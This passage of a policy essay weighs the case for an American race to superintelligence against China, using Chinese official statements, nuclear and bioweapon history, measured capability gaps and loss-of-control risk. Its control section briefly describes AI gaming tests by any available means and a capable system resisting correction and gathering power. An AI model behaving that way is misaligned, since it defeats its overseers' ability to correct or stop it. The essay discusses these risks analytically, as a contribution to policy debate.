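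But besides asking everyone to slow down, Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world", and The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) describes the ministry's statement as a response to his call for continued restrictions on chip sales. The warning, the restrictions and the large lead he wanted for democracies would together have looked to Beijing like a plan for America to slow down comfortably while China stayed behind. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that the Chinese government sees calls for a slower pace as an American attempt "to assert its technological dominance".

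Beijing's refusal of that offer doesn't show how it would respond to one that left neither side ahead. Wang's account suggests that China would distrust such an offer too, at least at first. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown might be the wrong way to approach the Chinese government and companies, but that the two countries could work together on many smaller things.

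In November, Mao Ning, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, raised the same objection to American leadership. UA.News' *China urges against blocs in AI development* reports that she urged countries not to form closed groups or put up ideological barriers in AI. A coalition of democracies that kept its lead over autocracies would be that kind of group.

In December, senior Chinese AI figures went further and objected to slowing down itself. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace rather than powerful people with vested interests. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls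 From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* treats these remarks as a rejection of the American executives' appeals.

Gao did allow an exception for systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, which he thought restrictions should target. Those are close to the systems that people who want a pause fear most, and much of the discussion in Hong Kong was about AI that builds its own successors. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, warned that a company may not know in advance when its model will cross the limits set for it. So people who refuse a general slowdown may still accept limits on the most dangerous kind of work. But they are advisers and academics, and can't commit the government to anything.

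The forum also took place after American companies had shown some restraint. Amodei and Altman said they had slowed their internal development in recent months, and Altman said this had put his company at a real competitive disadvantage. The Chinese speakers did not offer to do the same. This supports the racing argument, but only weakly, because outsiders could hardly check how much the companies had slowed, and the American government had just tightened its chip controls and was still promising to win the race.

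We should give official statements limited weight. A government that meant to race would also talk about cooperation, since talking wouldn't slow it down. Actions that would slow it down are better evidence, but China's are ambiguous. Graylin notes that China regulates its AI industry heavily, checks models before public release, and is building only a fraction of the infrastructure that America is. Some of those rules, however, exist to enforce political censorship, and China might build more if it could get the chips.

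The evidence suggests that China would probably keep developing AI during a unilateral American pause. There is much less evidence that China is racing for superintelligence, and almost none that America could do nothing to change its course. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a government with an AGI project spend heavily on monitoring Chinese AI development, for example by following the electricity use of Chinese data centres, tracking smuggled chips and keeping lists of the most important researchers. It reports evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress in the past. They can also underestimate it. Graylin says that neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before the company became famous in January 2025.

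### The German bomb

The physicists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb had good reason to fear Germany. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and that scientists in Berlin were repeating American experiments. By that autumn Germany had a uranium project and some of the best physicists in the world.

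The German project never became an industrial effort. In early 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the research. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that he had abandoned the bomb by the autumn of 1942, after the physicists told him to expect nothing for three or four years. General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942, so the American effort became serious at about the time Germany gave up on a bomb. German scientists kept trying to build a reactor but never got one to sustain a chain reaction.

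The Allies did not learn this for another two years. In late 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The Manhattan Project did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left at the end of the year because his reason for joining no longer existed. Hardly any of his colleagues followed him, and the United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

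In one respect this supports the racing argument. In 1939 nobody could rule out a German bomb, Hitler would have used one, and waiting for proof might have been fatal. A defender can say that it is better to race against a rival who isn't racing than to hold back from one who is. The Allies lost little by their mistake about Germany, judged by the dangers they had in mind in 1939.

The Allied race against Germany to build an atomic bomb helped to create a new rival. David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) tells how the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He guessed that they were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies confirmed his guess, and Stalin approved a small project during the war. Two weeks after Hiroshima, he set up a special committee to build a bomb as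 fast as possible. The Soviet Union would probably have built one eventually, but the race against Germany made it start sooner and gave it designs to copy.

The German case tests the fourth premise, and it shows that a rival can drop out for reasons of its own. Germany was not racing in 1943, and this was not a response to whether the Allies raced or held back, since Germany knew almost nothing about what they were doing.

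The comparison with AI is weakest on secrecy. Germany and the Allies were at war and could not talk, while Chinese companies sell their models abroad and publish papers on how they made them. It should be easier now to learn that a rival has given up, although a military project could still be hidden. Racing by mistake could also do more harm now. The Allies raced a rival that had given up, but they kept control of the weapon they built. If superintelligence can escape its makers' control, a country that races needlessly could cause a disaster that would not otherwise have happened.

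### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the United States had to decide whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds or thousands of times as powerful. The Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously advised against a crash programme. Its members knew the Russians might build the bomb anyway, but most argued that an American effort would not deter them and that America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted America to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke it.

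Truman overruled the committee on 31 January 1950, at a meeting that lasted about seven minutes. He reportedly asked his advisers whether the Russians could build the bomb. When they said yes, he answered, "In that case, we have no choice." He did not ask whether the Russians were building it, or whether they would still build it if America held back, though his conclusion depended on both.

Evidence that came out later mostly supports him. Soviet scientists had been studying a hydrogen bomb for several years before Truman's announcement, and Andrei Sakharov, who became its chief designer, had joined them in 1948. The Soviet government formally ordered the bomb less than four weeks after the announcement, which makes the order look like a reaction to America even though the work was already under way.

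Sakharov spent much of his later life opposing the arms race, yet he wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin and the men around him already understood what the weapon could do, and that "nothing could have dissuaded them" from building it. He thought they would have taken American restraint for a trick or for weakness and tried to exploit it. His opposition to the arms race makes him about as good a witness as the racing argument could have. But he was judging something that never happened, and he was a scientist at the time, outside Stalin's inner circle.

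If Sakharov is right, the fourth premise was true in 1950, but it does not follow that Truman had no choice. Herbert York, the first director of the laboratory at Livermore that designed many of America's hydrogen bombs, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have followed the advice of Oppenheimer's committee without serious danger. It could have continued its research, watched for a Soviet test and built a hydrogen bomb if one came. In the meantime it would have had far more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union. The United States exploded a full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb of the same general type in November 1955. Despite its three-year lead in the most powerful weapon ever made, the United States did not come to dominate the Soviet Union.

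York's advice works only if a country can safely come second for a while. In 1950 the United States could, because its older weapons still deterred an attack. Someone who believes superintelligence would make every other weapon useless will think it is too late to respond once the rival has succeeded. If that belief is right, Sakharov's testimony is more worrying for AI than it was for the bomb.

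Sakharov's reasoning also applies less easily to China. He thought Stalin could not be moved because Stalin already understood the weapon. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, China's leaders in 2025 had not decided that AGI was near, or that they wanted it. Stalin also had no reason to fear that a hydrogen bomb would take over the Soviet Union, whereas Xi has said publicly that he fears losing control of AI. That fear would give him a motive for restraint even if he trusted America no more than Stalin did.

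### Biological weapons

In the first two cases the United States never held back, so nobody can be sure how its rivals would have responded. It did hold back on biological weapons. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced them completely, without waiting for the Soviet Union to agree, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. In 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning them.

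The Soviet Union then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). The Soviets hid much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation set up in the early 1970s. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox and tried to make germs resistant to antibiotics. The West learned how big it was only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

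This is the best example for defenders of the fourth premise. America stopped alone, and its rival signed an agreement to stop too, but used both the American halt and the agreement as cover for going faster. Anyone who expects China to match American restraint has to explain why it would behave better than that rival did.

Part of the explanation may be that the Soviets did not believe in America's restraint. Ken Alibek, the former second in command at Biopreparat, recalled in *Biohazard* (1999) that his superiors had always told him the Americans were cheating too. He believed it until December 1991, when he visited the former American sites and found no weapons programme there. Nixon really had ended the American programme, but he had done little to show this to a suspicious Soviet officer. This fits the spiral model, in which each side arms out of fear, though the Soviet programme's leaders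 also benefited from their staff believing in an American threat. In either case, a rival is unlikely to change its behaviour in response to restraint it can't see.

The United States lost little by giving up biological weapons, which further weakens the racing argument. Nixon's advisers had concluded that these weapons were unreliable and that nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who pressed for the decision, also argued that America should not pioneer a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. Those reasons held whether or not the Soviet Union stopped too. It continued its program for twenty years after the United States stopped, and gained no power over the United States by doing so.

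The Soviet bioweapons program killed more than sixty of the country's own people in April 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

Two differences between this case and AI help the defender. America gave up a weapon it hardly wanted, while a pause in AI would cost its companies a great deal of money and might give up a military advantage. And if superintelligence is decisive, a rival that cheated on a pause could gain a decisive advantage, whereas twenty years of cheating left the Soviet Union with useless stocks of anthrax. A third difference helps the other side. Biopreparat could hide its work in buildings that looked like vaccine factories, but training a leading AI model today requires enormous data centres and a power supply to match, which are harder to hide.

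## Would superintelligence be decisive?

Whether a country can safely come second in AI for a while depends on what the winner could do. Defenders of racing say that the first to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines as enough superiority for "complete world domination".

This is a demanding standard. The United States already has the best AI and the strongest armed forces in the world, and it can't tell China what to do. To have a decisive strategic advantage, a country must be able to stop every other state, including those with nuclear weapons, from resisting it or catching up. Defenders usually get there in four steps:

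1. A country with a small lead in AI puts its systems to work on AI research, and an intelligence explosion makes the lead much larger.
2. With far more and better mental labour than anyone else, the country pulls ahead in science and in its economy.
3. It turns its wealth and inventions into military superiority.
4. Its forces can disarm or overrule every rival.

If each step were 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 41 percent. That is still alarming, so a few doubts about individual steps don't refute the argument. But someone who is 90 percent sure of the conclusion has to be about 97 percent sure of each step.

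### A threshold or a distance

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum number the levels of AI capability, starting with today's as level 1. Defenders of the race argument seem to hold a threshold view, in which AI at some level N beats every weaker system, including AI at level N−1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it at least as plausible that no single step is decisive and that dominance depends on the size of the gap. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

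On the threshold view, even a week's lead could be decisive. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, takes this view of AGI and concludes that each side will be driven to launch an unfinished, unsafe system before the other can.

On the distance view, a country can fall behind without losing. Suppose each level takes a month, America is at level 30 and China at level 26, and a country must be 15 levels ahead to dominate. If America stopped completely, China would catch up after four months but would need 19 months to reach level 45, where it would be 15 levels ahead. America could see that China had overtaken it, start work again and still be safe. So the warning that a pause longer than America's lead would let China dominate depends on the threshold view, or on an intelligence explosion that greatly speeds up progress through the levels.

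Scott Alexander gives an example of each kind of weapon in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. When America invented stealth bombers, its enemies had slightly worse, slightly less stealthy planes, but when it invented the atomic bomb, they had only ordinary bombs. He thinks AI is much more like the stealth bomber, except in the most extreme scenarios.

### Defeating a nuclear power

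The last of the four steps is the hardest. Katzke and Futerman point out that America might well win an all-out war with China today, but isn't willing to lose a major city to do so. An advantage is decisive only if it almost completely removes the risk of such a loss.

Suppose a country could fire 300 warheads at its attacker, and the attacker has the same independent chance of stopping each one, on the ground or in flight. If that chance is 99 percent, three warheads get through on average. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping them all, the attacker needs a more than 99.96 percent chance of stopping each one.

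Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that AI might help an attacker through better analysis of intelligence, which could reveal the positions of missiles and submarines, and through fast autonomous weapons that could knock out command centres. Aschenbrenner imagines swarms of tiny drones that slip behind enemy lines and sabotage nuclear forces. A single flaw in a command system might also disable hundreds of weapons at once. The assumption of independence would then fail, and the attacker's task would be much easier.

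Arbel and Tokson counter that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked, so hackers can't easily disrupt them. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the attack, so it would have to trust an untested plan from a system that nobody fully understood. If the plan was slightly wrong, the attacker would lose cities. A government might decline to take that risk even if the plan would have worked.

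A country might instead build defences so good that it no longer feared retaliation, and then give orders to other countries. Building these defences would take time, and its rivals could see it happening.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from its first test in July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. If any lead in a weapon was going to be decisive, this one should have been. The bomb helped to end the war with Japan, which was already losing and had no way to answer it. It did much less against the Soviet Union. In 1946 Moscow rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, to which the United States responded by flying in food and coal.

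One reason was a shortage of bombs. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found in declassified records that America had the parts for nine in mid-1946, thirteen in mid-1947 and fifty in mid-1948. None was assembled, and it took 39 men more than two days to put one together. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but would not make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. America had crossed a technological threshold in 1945, but it needed years of production before the bomb could decide a war with a large country, and by then the Soviet Union had the bomb too.

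America was also unwilling to use its lead in atomic weapons to stop rivals from building their own. General Groves wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" America would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make them, but Truman's government never tried. Arbel and Tokson argue that a lead in AI would raise the same problem, because a lasting win would require the leader to conquer its competitor, destroy its ability to do AI research and monitor it forever, or threaten it with annihilation until it submitted. Few of the politicians who talk about winning the race say they want any of this.

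Washington also misjudged how long its nuclear monopoly would last. Groves had said the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb. American intelligence thought the most likely date was mid-1953, and the CIA repeated this estimate in a report dated three weeks after the first Soviet test.

A defender of the premise can point out that each bomb needed its own plutonium, while a company that has trained an AI system can copy it at once and run as many copies as its chips allow. If cyberattacks were enough to disarm a rival, there would be no shortage like the one that limited America in 1948. There would be one if the winner needed drones, interceptors or undersea sensors, because factories would have to make them.

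### Laboratories, factories and armies

The third step assumes that the country with the best AI will also have the best weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied how earlier technologies with many uses, such as electricity, changed warfare. Their evidence suggests that anyone is rather unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly. Military strength depends largely on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and robotics has advanced more slowly than language models.

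Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy under Biden, doubts there is a single race to win. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he describes separate competitions to build the best models, to lead in computing infrastructure, to get other countries to use one's technology, and to put AI into robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one doesn't bring a lead in the others. American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent, but China could come out ahead in cheap models and in putting AI into machines. Kahl expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races, including one to get AI into national security organisations.

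The American military is so slow to certify new models that a rival seven months behind in research could have better AI in the field if it adopted new models faster.

Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology and industry, calls himself "a skeptic only of the decisive strategic advantage" in a passage that the Lowy Institute reprints. He accepts that AI is important. He wants America to build more power stations, revive its manufacturing and get companies to use AI, because otherwise China might do better once computing power is no longer the main limit.

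Arbel and Tokson doubt the second step too, as it applies to the economy. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, which protects the first company to grow large. AI models have little of this protection, since customers can switch to whichever is cheaper or more convenient.

All of this describes current AI. Someone who believes in superintelligence will say it could design the factories, run them and win Kahl's other contests as well. That may be true, but even a perfectly designed factory takes time to build, and the rival's AI keeps improving in the meantime. How much time the leader has depends on the size of its lead.

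### The lead needed and the lead observed

Nobody knows how large a lead in superintelligence would have to be to be decisive, but the present lead is easier to estimate. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It is implausible that a country with GPT-5.5 could have dominated one with GPT-5.

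Many of the best open models are Chinese, but comparing countries gives a somewhat longer lead. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. In October 2026, open models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, which matter more to armed forces than most others, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

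Other measurements differ on the trend. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that a US government testing centre put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and found the gap widening, while an independent index showed it holding steady. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that, according to an October analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence, the difference in test scores had shrunk to 3 percent from 15 percent earlier in the year. A 3 percent difference in scores is hard to convert into months, though, because models tend to score close together near the top of an old test. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from Tom's Hardware, suggested that the gap could grow to nine months as Washington stops Chinese companies from renting chips abroad and American companies make their models harder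 to copy.

These figures also measure something slightly different from the lead that matters for a pause. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level) from a forward-looking one (how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level). Epoch's four-month figure is a backward-looking gap. If open models gained 14 points a year, the recent average for the best models of any kind, they would need about seven months to make up 8 points.

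A lead of four to nine months is therefore a fair summary. It is far shorter than the 49-month nuclear monopoly, so it could be decisive only if AI made everything else happen much faster. Washington's anxiety about China does not come mainly from test results. Qian notes that Chinese models have consistently trailed in tests over the past year, yet people in Washington keep describing China as about to catch up.

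### How racing helps the rival keep up

American companies spend far more than Chinese ones. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet the American lead isn't growing quickly, partly because a follower can use the leader's work.

The easiest way for a lagging developer to catch up is to imitate the leader. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information to go on.

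A follower can also train its model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have got 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) this way, while about 4 billion were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into other models.

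But distillation has limits, and smaller models learn less from it. R1 scored about 80 percent on a hard mathematics test, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 73 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 29 percent. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make up for a severalfold shortage of computing power, but probably not a tenfold one. Distillation may also explain less of China's progress than American companies suggest. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, argues that it accounts for at most a small part of the strength of Kimi K3, Moonshot's 2026 model, and credits good work on data, algorithms and training.

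A spy could save even more time by stealing the model itself. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model if they have the chips and the skill. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum refer to a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest would keep out the best-equipped state spies. Most observers put AI companies at level two or three, and the companies could not reach level five within a few months.

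The Manhattan Project was far more secretive and still failed to keep its secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. David Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies, so theft saved it two or three years.

If a follower can reproduce whatever the leader does within seven months, it will stay about seven months behind however fast the leader moves. In that case, going faster would bring both countries to dangerous systems sooner without lengthening America's lead. Better security would lengthen the lead and doesn't require racing.

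Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, because they depend on huge investment and on skills nobody has fully written down. They think AI knowledge leaks more easily. But Epoch AI considers computing power the biggest factor in who can compete, which makes AI more like chipmaking than Arbel and Tokson allow. A large advantage in chips combined with a steady leak of ideas would produce roughly the measured gap, which lasts for years without becoming very large.

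Copying also makes being behind less frightening. If China took the lead, American companies could imitate and distil its models, and American spies could try to steal them. American companies might find copying harder than Chinese companies do now if China stopped publishing its work once it was ahead.

### Alexander's dilemma

Scott Alexander thinks that people who talk about the AI race contradict themselves. They say that AI is just another technology, so we needn't worry much about alignment. They also say that America must win the race, so the delay from alignment work would be unacceptable.

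Alexander argues that if AI is an ordinary technology, winning the race would not be decisive. Edison got rich from electricity, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country now has electricity. The same is true of cars and computers. A country that fell two years behind would have slightly worse AI and could steal the advances it lacked.

The race matters only if AI has a critical point at which it starts to improve itself without limit. A country might then go to bed six months behind and wake up to find that its rival had fusion power and starships. But in that case, Alexander thinks, the AI would almost certainly not be doing what its makers wanted. They would have had no chance to fix its faults at one level before it was a million levels further on. (He allows that if somebody knew how to align such a system, we would want them to finish first.)

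The first half of his argument is too hasty, because a technology that develops gradually can still be decisive if one country is far enough ahead. Industrial technology was ordinary in his sense, since many people developed it gradually and it eventually spread everywhere. Yet by 1839 Britain had enough of a lead to defeat China easily in the First Opium War and take Hong Kong. That lead was several decades, though, and no country has anything like that in AI.

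AI progress might also speed up over a year or two, faster than electricity spread but slower than an overnight takeoff. That could be fast enough to turn a lead of months into a large advantage, but slow enough for developers to test their systems as they go. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting months or years could leave either one project or several in control. Anyone who believes the race is both decisive and reasonably safe to run needs something like this middle case, and should explain why they expect it.

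### Can months become decades?

The leads observed today are short, but defenders of the premise have a good answer. A lead of the same length matters more as progress speeds up. Suppose a rival follows the leader's path exactly, four months behind. If the leader's capability doubles every year, the rival has about 79 percent of it. If it doubles every month, the rival has a sixteenth. Arbel and Tokson say that competitors would soon catch up unless self-improvement brought exponential returns. But if it did, the rival could fall further and further behind in capability while staying four months behind in time.

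Whether AI research can compound like this depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Researchers often measure this with r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research doubles. If AI systems do all the research and the supply of chips is fixed, the pace of research rises in proportion to software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

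If r is 2, each doubling of capability takes 71 percent as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the leader completes ten in just under 20 months. Compared with a rival four months behind, the leader is 1.6 times as capable when it finishes its first doubling and about 50 times as capable when it finishes its tenth. If r is one-half, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. With the same six-month first doubling and four-month lead, the leader is 1.5 times as capable as the rival after its first doubling and 1.2 times as capable after its second. Nobody has measured r for AI research well enough to know whether it is above 1.

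The model also leaves out experiments. Epoch AI says AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, so a million AI researchers might be left waiting for the same chips. Arbel and Tokson expect hardware, industry and electricity to become the limits, and note that diminishing returns are normal in technology.

There is no clear sign of an intelligence explosion so far. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models in September 2024. This is weak evidence against an explosion, because a steady rise in points may hide faster growth in what models can do, and AI systems are only beginning to do research on their own. Developers in both countries say their models already speed up their work. *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes the gains as perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing,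 and predicts that this will change within a few years.

Even a large speed-up might not be enough for domination. At ten times the normal speed, roughly what Aschenbrenner expects for military technology, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of ordinary progress. That is slightly shorter than the American nuclear monopoly, which failed to subdue the Soviet Union. His own example of a decisive advantage is the 1991 Gulf War. He puts the American-led coalition 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq, which also had no nuclear weapons. For a four-month lead to equal even 20 years, progress would have to be 60 times as fast as normal, and the leader would have to build and deploy its new weapons within those four months.

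Compounding also favours whoever has the most chips. Epoch AI expects that companies with more computing power will be able to run more AI researchers, which could widen their lead. In the model above, a country with a tenth of the computing power would take ten times as long for each doubling. If China caught up during an American pause but still had far fewer chips, its intelligence explosion would be much slower than America's. So the best argument that a lead can be decisive gives America less reason to fear a short pause, as long as it keeps its advantage in chips. On Epoch AI's estimate, that advantage seems fairly safe for two or three years and uncertain after that.

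The reply still shows that it would be reckless to assume leads will always matter as little as they do now. A decisive advantage is possible, and perhaps likely if r is well above 1, but it also depends on somebody keeping control of a system that changes faster than they can study it.

### Why a rival might attack first

Katzke and Futerman fully accept the premise that superintelligence would be decisive, but argue that this is a reason not to race. If it is decisive, an American project to build it threatens the survival of China and Russia as independent states, which gives them a reason to attack before it is finished. Waiting would be too late, because a decisive advantage would leave them unable to deter America.

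China could attack data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional missiles, and hope that America would not start a nuclear war in return. Suppose China believes the American project has a 50 percent chance of subjugating it, and that a limited strike has a 70 percent chance of stopping the project. If nuclear war is as bad as subjugation, striking is the better choice as long as the chance of it causing nuclear war is below about 41 percent. If China put the chance of subjugation at only 10 percent, that threshold would fall to about 7 percent. So the more decisive a rival believes superintelligence to be, the more risk it will accept to prevent it.

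Spying is a less violent option for China, but it doesn't help America win. China can keep pace if it can steal American research, and if security is too tight for that, it has to choose between submitting and attacking. Katzke and Futerman add that strict security would probably mean putting the whole project in a few places, which would make it easier to destroy. They also cite a war game about advanced AI in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

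They see three ways in which America could race without a serious risk of war, and find something wrong with each:

- Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence can do, but then they wouldn't be racing and America would have no need to.
- America might hide its progress, but a project of this size uses too much electricity, equipment and talent to stay secret.
- China might think that it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be so close that America would have no time to spare for safety.

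History gives some reason to doubt that a great power would attack. American officials considered striking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, and Soviet leaders considered it in 1969, but neither country did. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Katzke and Futerman could answer that none of these bombs would have given its owner power over everyone else. A defender of racing who relies on these precedents has to explain why China would tolerate an American superintelligence as calmly as America tolerated a Chinese bomb. One explanation is that China could still deter an attack, but in that case America could tolerate coming second too.

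The first of the three conditions is also weaker than Katzke and Futerman suggest. A rival that doesn't understand superintelligence today might understand it in two years, and America could race to finish before then. But that plan depends on not alerting the rival to superintelligence's importance, and the White House's AI Action Plan has already announced the race.

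## Would the winner control what it builds?

Even if nobody attacks the American project and the United States builds superintelligence first, the country benefits only if the system does what Americans want. Defenders of racing tend to take that for granted, perhaps because it was true of earlier weapons. An atomic bomb stays in its bunker until somebody orders its use. Katzke and Futerman point out that a superintelligence, by contrast, would get much of its military value from acting on its own.

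To control such a system, its developers must be able to direct it, correct it when it goes wrong and stop it if correction fails. They could train it towards the wrong goal, because it is hard to specify everything they want. They could also choose the right goal, but the system could learn a different one that produces the same behaviour in training. For example, an AI rewarded for passing tests may learn to pass them by any means available. Either fault might do little harm in a weak system, but a very capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to prevent people from correcting it and to gather power, which helps with almost any goal.

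If developers permanently lose control of AI, it matters little who built it first. A defender of racing can fairly say that loss of control comes in degrees. A developer might lose control of a system for a few days, recover it and still be ahead, in which case being first would still matter.

Nobody knows how likely the winner is to lose control of what it builds. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 to 10 percent, and whose average was between 15 and 20 percent. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". *Pacing consensus* (Sloan,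 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

These men work for two of the companies that are supposed to win the AI race for America. Their guesses could be far too high, but anyone who relies on those companies to stay in control should explain why the companies' own researchers are less confident.

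### Carlsmith's model

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, offers a simple model of what staying in control requires. He places AI systems on a single scale of capability. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far. The developer's safety range extends up to the most powerful system it could build and deploy safely. Development is safe as long as the frontier stays within the safety range.

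Carlsmith names three things that help keep AI development within the range a developer can handle safely. Safety progress extends that range, for instance through better ways to shape an AI's goals or to limit what it can do if it misbehaves. Risk evaluation is the ability to judge how dangerous the next step would be. Capability restraint is the ability to slow down or stop until the next step is safe.

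He compares this to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces are covered with slime that releases poison gas when touched. A heat lamp that safely melts the slime stands for safety progress, and a flashlight that reveals it stands for risk evaluation. The explorers must also be able to stand still while the lamp melts the slime. If they can't, a better flashlight will show them the slime but won't keep them from stepping in it.

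An example with invented numbers illustrates why restraint matters. Say a developer's frontier is at 10 and its safety range reaches 14. If capability rises by 2 points a month and the safety range by 1, the developer has four months before it starts building systems it can't handle. To stay safe after that, it must either halve its speed or double the rate of safety progress. A developer that has promised never to slow down has only the second option, and may not know how to do it.

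How far the safety range extends today depends partly on how hard alignment is, which Carlsmith says is set by nature. If alignment is easy, the range may already cover everything anyone plans to build, and racing adds little risk. If it is hard, a developer may need years of restraint. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he complains that people who admit the hard case is realistic but reject restraint are in effect saying "our plan is to die" if alignment proves hard.

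The model also supports one argument for racing. Each developer has its own frontier and its own safety range, and a reckless one can cause a disaster however careful the others are. If America stops, China's safety range doesn't grow unless somebody shares safety research. But fear of being overtaken weakens restraint in every developer, including the careful ones.

Carlsmith lists several things the model leaves out. Safety is a matter of probability, with no sharp line between safe and unsafe. A developer that could build a system safely might still choose a quicker, more dangerous method, and a race encourages that choice.

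### Less time and fewer people

A developer must redo much of the safety work for each new generation of AI, because a method that controls one system may fail on a more capable one. Suppose one generation needs six months of work by 100 safety researchers. If a racing developer allows three months and moves half of the researchers to making its models more capable, it does only a quarter of the safety work needed.

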